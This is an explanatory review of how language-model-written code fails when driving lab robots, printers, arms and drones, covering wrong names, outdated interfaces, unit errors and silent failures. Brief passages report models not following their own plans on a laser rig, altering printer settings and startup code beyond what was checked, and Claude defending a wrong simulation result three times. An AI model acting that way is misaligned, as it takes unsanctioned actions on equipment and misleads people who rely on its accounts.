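# Failure modes when language models write code that drives physical equipment

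## How model-written code comes to drive a machine

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Computer code is text too, so the same model can write programs. People now use language models to write code for pipetting robots, electrical test instruments, microscopes, 3D printers, drones, robot arms and the industrial computers that run production lines. Like any control program, this code sends commands to a device and sometimes reads back what happened. A mistake in it can lead to a dropped part or a spoiled sample, even when nobody involved meant to cause harm.

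Language models began writing code that drives machines only a few years ago. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) connected GPT-4 to a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes between small wells, and had it write and run the code for two well-known chemical reactions. In August 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic, none of them roboticists, took 181 minutes to complete four basic programming tasks on a four-legged robot with help from the company's model Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same four tasks to a newer Claude model working alone, and it finished them in under ten minutes. Connecting to a machine and writing code that runs has become easy, but controlling something that moves is not yet easy. The newer model still failed to bring a beach ball back to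 base, which takes constant small corrections as the ball rolls off course.

### One command, from sentence to heater

Suppose a chemist types a request to warm the plate to 60 °C and then add the reagent. The model turns this into a few lines of Python that call the robot's API, the set of functions or commands through which a program operates a device. The program has to load the heating module under its exact name and then give it a setpoint, the value the device should reach.

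The interface passes the call to a driver, the software layer that turns general commands into the signals a particular device accepts. The driver converts "Set temperature, 60" into a short message and sends it over a USB cable. A small processor inside the heating module runs firmware, the program that the manufacturer installed. The firmware stores the 60, repeatedly reads a temperature sensor, and switches current through the heating element until the reading matches.

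Each link can stop only some mistakes. The interface will normally reject a name that does not exist, and the firmware may reject 600 °C because the heater cannot reach it. But no link has a record of what is in the wells. If the solvent is acetone, which boils at 56 °C, every link accepts the command for 60 °C and the sample boils away.

The same gap shows up on real hardware. *I gave Claude a laser* describes how an experimental physicist connected Claude to a bench power supply, a cheap laser diode and an optical power meter. Commands passed from the chat window through two small servers, a layer of Python and the operating system's driver to the supply. The description of the current command given to Claude permitted 0 to 5 amperes, a range that suits the supply. But the diode began to emit laser light at roughly a hundredth of an ampere, so almost the whole permitted range lay above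 the point that mattered in the experiment.

### Three arrangements

How a mistake enters this chain, and who can see it first, depends a good deal on when the model writes the code.

**Some control programs are written once and reused.** The model helps write the program, a person tests it, and the same code then runs for months. In *From text to test*, Fébba, Egbo and colleagues (2024) built one this way for a Keithley 2400, an instrument that applies a voltage or current to an electronic component and measures the response. ChatGPT wrote the code through rounds of testing and correction. Its first attempt at a sweep, in which the instrument steps through a series of voltages or currents, left out the command that switches the output on. A later version timed out because the software stopped waiting before the instrument had finished measuring.

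A third fault from the same project involved the number of points in a sweep, which is the distance from start to stop, divided by the step size, plus one. Going from 0 to 5 volts in half-volt steps gives 11 points. Going from 5 down to 0 gives minus 9, unless the code takes absolute values first. Early versions did, but the absolute values disappeared when ChatGPT reorganized the code. A test that only swept upward would not have caught the fault. Reused code typically carries this risk. It stays unchanged long enough for someone to examine it, but a fault in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for a long time and then repeat on every run that takes that branch.

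Testing the code in small pieces helps. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) describes splitting the job into parts, testing each part on the hardware and evaluating the result before moving on. The paper applies this method to a similar instrument and a motorized stage. Larger projects include the microscope control system in the University of Cambridge's *AI-Powered Code Compresses Microscope Software Development from Months to Weeks* (2026).

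Factories mostly use this arrangement too. An industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs most factory machinery, and it repeats its program in cycles called scans. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program once on those readings and updates its outputs. Stored values, such as the current step of a job or the time on a timer, carry over from one scan to the next. With a scan every 10 milliseconds, a gripper that needs half a second to close is still closing 49 scans after the command went out, and the program has to respond sensibly in each of those scans.

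*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this failure. A model-written program in Structured Text, a text language for PLCs, commands a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits a fixed time, and then commands a lift to rise. If the gripper is slow, even within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program treats sending a command as proof that the action is complete. Kim and colleagues tested programs like this in a simulated plant and found that tasks became much harder as more things had to wait for each other. Programs from GPT-5.5 completed 84% of cases that involved one basic function and 25% of those in which independent jobs shared equipment.

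A model can write a new program for each request, as GPT-4 did in Python for Boiko and colleagues' liquid-handling robot. When the researchers asked for reactions that needed a heater-shaker module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended, the model got the module's name wrong. It then looked up the documentation and corrected the program. The corrected program ran, and chemical analysis found the intended products.

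That episode ended well, but it shows the weakness of having the model write a new program each time. Any of these programs can contain wrong names, wrong units or functions from an old version of the interface, and an earlier successful run is weak evidence that new code will work. Even the same request can lead to different chemistry, as Boiko and colleagues saw when the model's choice of starting material changed from run to run.

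**Some models call device commands one at a time**, so there is no finished program to inspect. The model gets a menu of commands, picks one, receives the result and picks the next. Say a robot arm has to lift a vial out of a rack. The model sends a command to move to a position, then one to close the gripper, then one to move upward. The arm's controller calculates the joint angles for each move. If the vial slips, the model gets no sign of it unless it requests a gripper reading before the upward move. The laser experiment used this arrangement, and so does the Model Hardware Standard, a set of common device commands described in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026).

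A fixed menu prevents most invented functions (calls to a function, argument or device name that the interface lacks), but a model can still put valid commands in the wrong order. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) reports on such a menu for electron microscopy. All 120 conventional software tests passed every time. Of the 15 tests in which a small language model had to choose the commands, three failed repeatedly because the model sometimes swapped steps in a sequence. A larger model would probably do better on those tests, but this type of error can occur even with a well-made menu.

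Then there are commands that are correct in themselves and wrong at that moment. Trailor, in *Six layers of defence for an AI agent over a 3D printer*, gives the plainest case: a firmware restart is harmless when the printer is idle and ruins the job when it is printing. Feedback helps here, when the model makes use of it. Asked to bring the laser to 5 milliwatts, Claude homed in on the target in all three runs and landed within 1.3% of it. Asked instead to write a careful plan for staying *below* the point where the diode starts to lase, and then to carry it out, it wrote sensible plans six times and followed none of them. Five of the six runs crossed the line. (The model in these tests was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.)

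Real set-ups mix these arrangements. Trailor's printers took commands from a Claude agent and from background programs that ran on their own, and both caused trouble.

### How these mistakes differ from ordinary bugs

When software only handles data, its author can try again after a failure. *NS-Copilot* (2026), a system that writes and runs scripts to analyze neuroscience data, failed in 25 of 325 attempts to run a script, each time with an explicit error message. Most failures came from wrong variable names or mismatched labels, and the rest from libraries that the test environment did not allow. Each failure used up one attempt and left nothing to clean up, and the system moved on to the next script. The number of faulty scripts is presumably a bit higher, because the count leaves out any that ran smoothly but gave a wrong answer.

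When a script fails on a machine, somebody usually has to clean up after it. Some of its effects, such as mixed liquids or a drilled hole, can't be undone. The corrected script then starts from whatever state the failed one left behind, such as a half-filled plate, a hot heater, or an arm parked in the wrong place.

The machine also takes time to respond, as the slow gripper showed, while the program can move on within milliseconds. The program gets only partial information about the result, because equipment measures only a few things about itself. A simple liquid handler may track its pipette's position exactly but have no sensor to detect whether any liquid came out.

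Together, these problems can make an entire run fail without an error message. In one laser test, Claude left the supply's voltage at 0 and kept raising the current setpoint, eventually to 2.2 amperes. No current flows without voltage, whatever the setpoint, so the light reading stayed flat. The supply accepted every command because each one was valid. In another run, where the voltage was merely too low, Claude used up all 50 permitted steps in much the same way. Reading back the actual current from the supply would have revealed the problem, as it did in the one run where Claude checked it at every step.

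It is hard to say how common such silent failures are. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for open-source liquid handlers, describes them as routine, with faults going unseen until a later test fails or an operator spots an empty well. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of model-written code for running machine learning on small embedded devices, likewise found that many failures were silent or hard to trace, though neither statement gives a rate.

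### When someone notices

The same mistake can waste a second or a week of work, depending on when someone notices it, so it makes sense to sort failures by that moment.

| Noticed | What it looks like | Example | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before running | A checker, a reader or a simulated run finds the fault | Steps in the wrong order, found against a simulator | Minutes of editing |
| During the run | The program or device stops with an error, or an operator sees something odd | Fébba and colleagues' timeout in the middle of a sweep | A lost run, perhaps some material |
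| At the moment of damage | A collision, a spill, a ruined workpiece | Trailor's firmware restart during a print | The part, the tool, possibly an injury |
| Only later, in bad data | Results that make no sense, or that look fine and are wrong | The empty well in *AEGIS* | Every run since the fault began |

The same error can fall in different rows of the table, depending on which checks are in place. For the gripper program with its fixed wait, a simulator that includes a slow gripper exposes the fault before the program runs on the machine, and a sensor that confirms the grip can stop the lift during the run. Without either, the workpiece may fall, or the line may carry on and pack an empty box that a customer later finds. Most safeguards move a fault up the table. Faults in the last row deserve more worry than they tend to get, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them.

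The easiest way to catch a fault earlier is a dry run, a term engineers use for two different things. A *software dry run* executes the program with no machine attached, while a stand-in answers its commands. The microscopy tests above were software dry runs, with every command sent to a simulator. A *physical dry run* uses the real machine without the real material or with the tool disengaged, such as a liquid handler moving over empty plates or a milling machine tracing its path above the workpiece. A software dry run can reveal a missing function or commands in the wrong order at no risk, but detecting a plate in the wrong slot takes a physical one. A physical dry run also shows real speeds and near collisions, though it reveals little about how a thick liquid or a heavy load will behave.

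### Damage and injury on record

Public evidence is limited. Searches of incident databases, news and technical write-ups up to early December 2026 found no injury traced to control code written by a language model.

The best-documented near miss comes from Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the first round of the robot-dog experiment. One team, using a program that Claude had largely written, told its robot to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five meters away, and the organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes the arithmetic error to the team members, so this is not a clear example of a failure caused by model-written code, but the code had no check that would have caught their mistake.

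Most of the other cases involve printers. Trailor lost prints in two incidents in March 2026. In the first, a clog detector triggered a series of recovery steps, and one of them saved the configuration, which restarted the firmware mid-print. In the second, a background program sent the restart command directly. A hobbyist who writes as jakewalklate reports that in April 2026, while looking for a memory fault in a 3D printer, Claude changed the startup sequence to switch off networking and added an endless loop. The loop used all of the printer's single processor core, and the machine locked up. In *I let AI fix my printer*, onlydole reports that Claude wrote zeros to a group of settings in an office printer without first finding out what they controlled.

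Larger accidents have been reported, but they are of other kinds. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) concerns security research, not everyday control code. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) covers a humanoid robot that thrashed near workers, and attributes the malfunction to badly tuned balancing algorithms. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, incident numbers had reached 1,825 by November 2026. Its *Incident 1825* (2026), in which a self-driving bus struck a stone wall, is fairly typical of the physical cases.

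The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the practice is safe. Accident reports seldom mention who or what wrote the machine's program. Hobbyists blog about their broken printers, but a company that wrecks a spindle has little reason to tell anyone. Nobody publishes a count of how many machines run model-written code, so no one can calculate an accident rate from the known cases.

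## Invented commands, wrong names and outdated interfaces

Coding mistakes are easier to count than accidents, because researchers can have a model write hundreds of programs and see which ones run. Many of the mistakes they find are wrong names. A program must use the exact names in a device's interface, but a language model produces names from patterns in its training text. If most devices in that text switch off with `deactivate()`, the model will tend to write `deactivate()` for the next device too, whether or not that device has the command.

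The table shows five ways to get a call wrong. Most of the examples involve the Heater-Shaker, a module that warms and shakes a plate of samples on Opentrons liquid-handling robots. Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker Module* gives the correct names for most of them.

| Mistake | Example | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `hs_mod.deactivate()` | The heater and the shaker have separate off commands | Error |
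| Invented argument | `hs_mod.set_target_temperature(75, wait=True)` | The function takes only a temperature | Error |
| Wrong identifier | `hs_adapter.load_labware("nest_96_wellplate_200ul")` | The plate's full name ends in `_flat` | Error |
| Outdated call | `mag_mod.engage(height=12)` | Version 2.14 of the interface removed `height` | Error from 2.14 on |
| Misused function | `hs_mod.set_target_temperature(75)`, meant to wait until the plate is hot | The function starts the heater and returns at once | No error |

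The last row is a harder case because the line is valid Python and a valid command. According to Opentrons' *heater shaker*, the function returns without waiting for the module to reach its target. If the next line adds a reagent that needs 75 °C, the reagent goes into a cold plate. The function that waits has a very similar name, `set_and_wait_for_temperature()`.

### Which names go wrong

Robot arms produce the same mistakes. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, had models adapt programs written for one arm or gripper to another, mostly in simulation and mostly with small models that can run on a robot's own computer. They list typical error messages, including these:

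| Error message | What the program did |
|---|---|
| `Environment has no attribute 'get_object_position'` | Called a function that does not exist |
| `sawyer_pick() got unexpected keyword argument 'approach_distance'` | Added an invented argument to a real function |
| `Object 'drawer' not found in scene` | Named an object that was not there |
| `name 'ball_position' is not defined` | Used a value that it had never set |
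| `Object 'green_cube' is not reachable` | Asked for a movement that the arm could not make |

Their list gives kinds of error without saying how common each one is. But it does suggest where the inventions come from. On one arm, called Panda, the command to pick something up is `pick()`, and it accepts an argument named `approach_axis`. On the Sawyer arm the command is `sawyer_pick()`, which has no approach argument of any kind. So `approach_distance` looks like a leftover from a neighboring interface, slightly garbled. (On a third arm, the UR5, the same action is `ur5_grasp_at()`.)

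A function with a similar name can also be the wrong replacement. An ordinary gripper releases an object with `open_gripper()`, while a suction gripper does so with `deactivate_vacuum()`, and the two names aren't similar. When Choi and colleagues replaced unavailable functions with those with the most similar names, the robot completed 58% of its tasks. It completed 83% when replacements were chosen by what each function does.

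The best evidence for real laboratory equipment comes from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), in which o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote scripts for an Opentrons robot to carry out a standard laboratory procedure. A human assistant loaded each script exactly as written and, if it failed to load, pasted the error message back to the model. The most common errors were wrong identifiers for labware (the plates and tubes on the robot's deck), such as the exact name for one brand's 96-well plate. Wrong commands for the gripper that moves plates were also common. The model consistently fixed these after seeing one error message. Once the scripts loaded, all three runs finished without a fault.

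There were only three runs, and a person made sure each error reached the model. Liu and colleagues also tested newer models on writing such a script, with automatic grading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten of their attempts, while nine human experts averaged 20%. The models could search the web and test their scripts in the manufacturer's simulator before submitting, so the scores don't show how often their first drafts were correct.

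### When the interface changes

Manufacturers rename functions, drop arguments and change defaults, and a model's training text doesn't include changes made after it was collected. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries (collections of ready-made functions), all made after the models' training data ended. Each model had to write a short program using each changed function, and the prompt described the change.

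The models failed about a third of the time, even with the full documentation and an instruction to check their own work. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not use the change, and another 781 contained an attempt to use it but did not run. In one case, GPT-4o mini used the older `numpy.unique` even though the prompt explained the new function `numpy.unique_values`. Among the programs that did not run, 27% had wrong arguments and 16% relied on behavior the function does not have. Nearly half failed for reasons unrelated to the change.

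The models had more trouble with functions that had changed slightly than with brand-new ones. When an argument moves or is renamed, most of the old call pattern is still correct, and the models tended to reuse all of it. Today's best models would presumably do better than these older ones, but the libraries were among the most popular in Python, and far fewer examples exist online for a pump or a microscope stage.

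Some changes to device interfaces produce an error when a script gets them wrong, and others do not. Opentrons' *Versioning* lists more than twenty versions of the company's Python interface. Each script declares the version it was written for, and the robot follows that version's rules. Many changes between versions produce errors. For example, a script written for version 1 will not run under version 2, and a script that declares a version older than 2.13 cannot use the Heater-Shaker.

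Other changes cause no error. Version 2.6 changed the default speed at which some pipettes move liquid. Before version 2.14 fixed it, the `pause()` command took effect only when the script reached another command of a certain type. A script that declares 2.13 could therefore keep pipetting after a pause that was supposed to let someone swap a plate. A model can easily produce this mismatch by copying the version number from an old example and the commands from a new one.

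### The case for not worrying

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that the real danger is code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, rather than the invented functions programmers often complain about. An invented function causes an error as soon as the program runs, and the programmer can then fix it or give the error message to the model to fix. False sentences in prose trigger no such error and look just like true ones. Willison argues that the only way to find code that runs but does the wrong thing is to run it and closely check what it does.

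For software that only handles data, this seems right. The *ABC-Bench* runs partly support it for hardware as well, because the errors appeared while the scripts were loading, before the robot had moved. But the argument assumes that a failed run costs nothing, and on a machine that depends on which line fails. Take this script, which should shake and heat a plate for ten minutes:

```python
hs_mod.close_labware_latch()
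hs_mod.set_and_wait_for_shake_speed(500)
hs_mod.set_and_wait_for_temperature(75)
protocol.delay(minutes=10)
hs_mod.deactivate()
```

Python reads the whole file before running it and rejects the file if a bracket is missing. It does not check whether a method such as `deactivate()` exists until it reaches the line that calls it.

The first four lines run normally. The latch closes, the plate starts shaking at 500 rpm, the heater reaches 75 °C, and ten minutes pass. Then the script stops with an error because the Heater-Shaker has no `deactivate()` method. The heater and shaker stay on, because the robot does not switch off this module when a script ends or someone cancels it. If the script started at six in the evening and nobody comes in until eight the next morning, the samples spend almost fourteen hours at 75 °C.

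Calling `deactivate()` on the Opentrons Heater-Shaker is an easy mistake to make, because Opentrons' *Python API* lists that method for two other heating devices, the Temperature Module and the Thermocycler. The Heater-Shaker needs two calls, `deactivate_heater()` and `deactivate_shaker()`. Opentrons' *Safety Information and Regulatory Compliance* warns that the Heater-Shaker's surfaces can reach 95 °C and cause burns, so a module left heating overnight could injure the person who finds it.

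Willison's account of the error still holds. The message names the missing method, and the correction takes a minute. The samples are ruined all the same. Had the invented call been on the first line, the failure really would have cost nothing. But commands that switch things off usually come last, when everything is on. A wrong name can also sit in a branch that runs only when something has already gone wrong, such as a sensor reading too high, and no ordinary run will reveal it. (How to write shutdown code that runs even after an error is a separate problem.)

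Opentrons software would normally catch the error in this script, because it analyzes a script before running it and every run reaches the faulty line. There is no such check when the same commands are typed into a notebook, where each one runs as soon as the user enters it. Scripts for the many instruments that come with only a plain Python library also run unchecked.

Some invented names don't cause an error. Suppose a pump has a setting called `flow_rate` and the script contains `pump.flowrate = 5`. By default, Python creates a new attribute called `flowrate`, which nothing uses, and the pump continues at its old speed. Many bench instruments also take their commands as plain text, and Python does not check whether those commands are valid. An instrument that receives an unknown command may only record an error in its own memory, and the program won't detect it unless it queries the instrument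 for errors.

A misused function that raises no error is probably still worse than an invented one that does, as Willison ranks them. But on equipment, an invented function is a minor problem only if it is found before the machine starts.

### Right name, wrong idea

The perfect scores in *ABC-Bench* suggest that the strongest current models seldom leave an invented function call in a finished script when the interface has good public documentation and the models can test their work.

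Models do much worse when the request contains a false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by requesting help with a JavaScript package that does not exist, and sixteen answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate of such inventions in the study, described another imaginary package as a Microsoft product, which would discourage most readers from checking. The laboratory equivalent is a chemist who asks for a module by a half-remembered name. A few months earlier, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) had tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, for invented package names and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

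With ordinary requests, strong models seem weakest at finding out what a function does. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) gave models 741 small Python functions with the code hidden. The models could call each function freely and see the results, then had to describe what it did. The best performer, Claude 4 Opus, described more than 45% of the functions poorly.

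Ashok and colleagues then sorted the failures of the three strongest models. In 49% of them, the model stopped before trying enough different inputs. In another 43%, it settled on an explanation that its own tests had disproved. For example, one function returned "true" only if an uppercase letter came directly after a lowercase one. Claude 4 Opus tried "ABC" and got "false", but still concluded that the function checks for at least one uppercase letter. The study also attributes 0.7% of failures to hallucination, which here means made-up test results, not invented functions.

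These were simple functions that stored nothing between calls and controlled no machine. Equipment is harder to explore. Suppose a model tests `set_target_temperature(40)` on a Heater-Shaker that is already at 40 °C from an earlier job. The next temperature reading is 40, so the function appears to wait until the heater reaches its target. Only a test from cold would show that it doesn't, and that takes several minutes. Testing a pipetting command uses up liquid, and some commands are unsafe to test at all. A model that stops exploring too early even when tests are quick and use no materials will probably do no better with equipment.

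### Judging the remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the model the documentation, which helped more than anything else Ashik and colleagues tried. With only a short description of the change, 75% of programs tried to use the changed function, and 43% of those ran. With the documentation added, 93% tried to use it and 66% of those ran, so the overall success rate rose from roughly 32% to 62%. Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their code against the documentation raised the share that ran to about 74%.

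The manual has to match the version the machine runs, though. To wait for the Heater-Shaker to warm up, a script calls `wait_for_temperature()` in versions before 2.27 and should use `wait_for_tasks()` from 2.27 on. A model that relies on the newest manual can therefore write the wrong command for a robot that nobody has updated in two years.

If the manual is too long to paste in, the model can search the documentation for the relevant pages. GPT-4 corrected its wrong module name this way in the work by Boiko and colleagues. A search that finds nothing is also useful, since it may mean that the requested device doesn't exist. But the model has to start the search itself, and it is less likely to do so when it is confident of a wrong name. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with testing, where models had access to the manufacturer's simulator but did not always use it thoroughly.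 They suspect this is why the real runs, in which a person kept going until no loading errors remained, succeeded more often than the automatically graded ones.

Giving a model a list of valid names stops most inventions, but the model can still choose the wrong name. Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked models for a program that turns off a car's windshield wipers when the hood is open. With a one-line request, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex (an OpenAI coding model) all made up signals that the car's interface does not have. Given a list of 20 real signals, they stopped making up signals, but all three chose a setting for the wiper system's mode instead of the one for the wiping mode.

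The third remedy is to check every name before sending the first command. A short program can collect each function, argument and identifier in the script and compare them with the interface installed on that particular machine. For the heating script, the core of the check is `hasattr(hs_mod, "deactivate")`, which tests whether the module has such a method. It returns `False` before the heater turns on. Loading all modules and labware at the top of the script also helps, because a wrong identifier then fails before anything moves. Of the four remedies, this is probably the most worthwhile for equipment, because a wrong name then causes the harmless error that Willison describes instead of stopping the machine halfway through a run. The check can't catch a real function used for the wrong purpose, and it would have missed the wrong wiper signal.

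Finally, feeding errors back to the model seems to work well when its code is already nearly right. In the *ABC-Bench* runs, one message was usually enough. In the wiper tests, none of the three models had a working program after five attempts with the one-line request, and fixing one error sometimes introduced several others. When Pavel and colleagues supplied both the signal list and a partly written program, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one correction and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded. Its last two versions ran without an error message but left the wipers on, and it eventually described the task as impossible.

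Each round of feedback can also do damage if the error messages come from runs on the real device. The corrected script starts again from the top and may add the same reagent to the same wells a second time. Collecting the errors from a name check or a software dry run is much safer. Someone should also read what the model changed. A model told that `deactivate()` does not exist could delete the line, and the script would then finish without an error but leave the heater on.

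## Wrong units, coordinate frames and positions

A model can write the correct command but give it a number in the wrong unit. The line `arm.rotate(90)` sends an arm only the number 90, and the arm's manual specifies whether that means degrees or radians. If the model assumed the wrong unit, neither Python nor the arm can detect the mistake. The same mistake can happen with lengths, volumes and speeds.

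Positions also depend on a coordinate frame, meaning the point a program measures from and the directions of its axes. Suppose a camera stands half a meter to the left of a robot arm, facing the same way, and locates a vial 200 mm straight ahead of it. If the script passes those coordinates to the arm unchanged, the gripper reaches for a point 200 mm straight ahead of the arm, which is half a meter to the right of the vial.

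### Four mistakes in figures

If a script commands a joint to turn by 90, meaning degrees, but the interface takes radians, the command is for about 14.3 full turns (90 ÷ 2π). Most arm joints can't make even two, and the driver's range limits will probably stop the movement. In the reverse case, the script sends 1.57, meaning a quarter turn in radians, to an interface that takes degrees. The joint then moves by only 1.57 degrees, which an onlooker could easily miss.

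Milling machines and many 3D printers take their commands in G-code, a plain-text language in which `X10` means "go to 10 on the X axis". A separate line sets the unit, `G21` for millimeters or `G20` for inches, and that unit stays in force until another line changes it. If a model leaves the line out, the machine may still be in inches from the previous job. Ten inches is 254 mm, so a cutter that should stop at 10 mm keeps going for another 244, through whatever is in the way. (G-code validators can catch a missing unit line.)

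Confusing microliters with milliliters makes a volume wrong by a factor of 1,000. If a script should add 50 microliters to a well but sends the value 50 to a pump that takes volumes in milliliters, the pump will try to dispense 50 milliliters. A well in a standard 96-well plate holds about a third of a milliliter, so nearly all of the liquid would spill onto the deck.

In drone code, the usual mistake is giving the altitude the wrong sign. Many flight controllers use axes that point north, east and down, so a height above the takeoff point is a negative number. A script that sends +10 to reach a height of 10 meters specifies a point 10 meters underground. A parked drone stays where it is, but one hovering at 30 meters flies down toward the ground. Language models' training text includes both conventions. For example, of two simulators that drone researchers often use, AirSim treats down as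 positive and Gazebo treats up as positive.

Smaller errors can be harder to recognize. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot-folding contest, describes one that lasted until two days before the deadline. An update to LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, changed how it reported the positions of five arm joints, from a scale of −100 to 100 to degrees. Most of these joints can turn through about 200 degrees, so one unit on the old scale was nearly one degree. The numbers on the screen therefore looked right, but every joint was off by roughly 10%. A language model didn't cause this error, but one working from outdated examples could easily make it.

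### How often models mix up units

Most of the evidence comes from simulation and design code, where no machine moves. For *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues had Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for GTOC 12, a competition problem about sending a fleet of spacecraft to mine asteroids. After going through more than 600 rounds of debugging by hand, they named inconsistent units and coordinate frames as the most critical and pervasive source of error. The programs mixed kilometers with meters and days with seconds. Often the problem statement used one unit, an outside library used another, and the program didn't convert between them.

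In one of these mix-ups, the program passed distances in astronomical units to a routine that needed them in kilometers to calculate a path between two points in space. An astronomical unit is about 150 million kilometers, the distance from Earth to the Sun, so the routine placed Earth one kilometer from the Sun and found no path. The model often treated this kind of failure as a sign that it was searching too few launch dates, and repeatedly widened the search. It rarely printed the distances, which would have revealed the cause.

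Gemini 2.5 Pro understood much of the physics, earning about 17 out of 26 points when graded on its mission plans alone. But no program in the study passed the competition's official checker, even though the researchers had added a warning about consistent units to the instructions after early tests.

Del Campo and colleagues don't give a number of unit errors, but Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) do in *Text2Model*. They asked for simulations of 26 chemical reactors in Modelica, a language for modeling physical systems, and deliberately varied the units in the requests. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made 50 mistakes in converting values and mixed incompatible units in its equations another 63 times, an average of more than four unit errors per reactor. On four reactors of less familiar kinds, it made only six unit errors in total, so the rate clearly depends a lot on the request.

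Newer models still make such mistakes. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested how well eight models, the latest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. In the hardest task, a projectile hits a block of niobium at 2 kilometers per second. In the LAMMPS unit setting suited to metals, speeds are in ångströms per picosecond, each equal to 100 meters per second, so the correct value is 20. Scripts frequently used 2000, which made the projectile 100 times too fast. Others confused ångströms with multiples of the spacing between atoms in the crystal. Only 1 of the 80 scripts for this task was fully correct, though wrong units were one of several causes.

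In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run its script through an automatic checking tool. The script multiplied by the crystal spacing one time too many, which made the block 3.3 times too large in each direction and about 36 times too large in volume. It passed every automated check, but an expert reviewer found the error. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same task correctly with the same tool, in a single attempt.

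*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) logs every failure that occurred while a newcomer to the field used OpenAI and Anthropic models to simulate a furnace that grows graphene. GPT-5.4 swapped the axes that run along and across the furnace tube. Claude Opus 4.6 entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams and inverted a formula for gas density. The simulated film then grew about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this, Claude defended the result three times, with increasingly detailed physical arguments.

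Equivalent measurements on machines don't seem to exist, though drone research comes closest. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) used simulators to test programs that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, wrote for five kinds of drone mission. Only 17 of 50 runs succeeded on the first attempt, but 44 succeeded with automatic checks and up to three rewrites. The checks caught wrong altitudes, among other failures, but the study doesn't separate altitude errors caused by a flipped axis or a wrong unit from those caused by an ordinary bad choice of height.

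Models do much better when they don't have to write the program. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, gave eleven models a menu of ready-made drone commands. Eight of them completed at least 90% of their runs on six simulated flying missions, and on real quadcopters, models from five providers completed an unfamiliar mission ten times out of ten. These results aren't fairly comparable with Astu and colleagues' because the missions were different. But the programmer of such a menu can set the units and axes once, which presumably removes many chances to get them wrong.

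Human programmers mix up units too. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, cites a 2017 study by Ore and colleagues in which an automatic detector found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Another checker found an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by dividing by a million instead of multiplying, which made the result a trillion times too small. Ore and colleagues studied published systems that people had presumably run and corrected, whereas the GPT-4o figure is for first drafts, so the 11% doesn't show that people are more careful than GPT-4o.

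In the best-known case, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds its interface specified. A pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so navigators underestimated the effect of each thruster firing, and the spacecraft came in too low over Mars.

### Positions that a robot can't use

A target position can be in the right unit and coordinate frame and still be unusable by the robot. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how this and other failures arise when models write code for robot arms. They used two existing systems that turn plain-language requests into robot code, VoxPoser and Code as Policies, and varied the task, the model and the amount of detail in the request. They ran each of the 216 resulting combinations 50 times, for 10,800 trials, mostly in simulation.

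The eight models are old, so their success rates matter less today than the kinds of failure. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024. The other three were the max, plus and turbo versions of Alibaba's Qwen available in early 2025.

The instructions told the models that x ran from front to back, y from left to right and z upward, which probably prevented much confusion about coordinate frames. But one sample request in the paper gives the robot's workspace as (100, 100, 100) without specifying the units.

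Ying and colleagues sorted the failures into four behaviors:

- *Nonsense*: the robot's software can't run the output, for example because the model mixed explanations into the code.
- *Disorder*: the steps come in the wrong order, such as opening the gripper before it reaches the bin.
- *Infeasible*: the code sends the arm somewhere it can't go.
- *Badpose*: the gripper reaches the right place at the wrong angle.

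The camera's view extended beyond the arm's reach, and the model used the coordinates the camera reported without any check that the arm could reach them. When a target was out of reach, the arm moved to the edge of its workspace and stopped, and the command never finished. Checking each target against the arm's workspace before sending the command would have prevented this.

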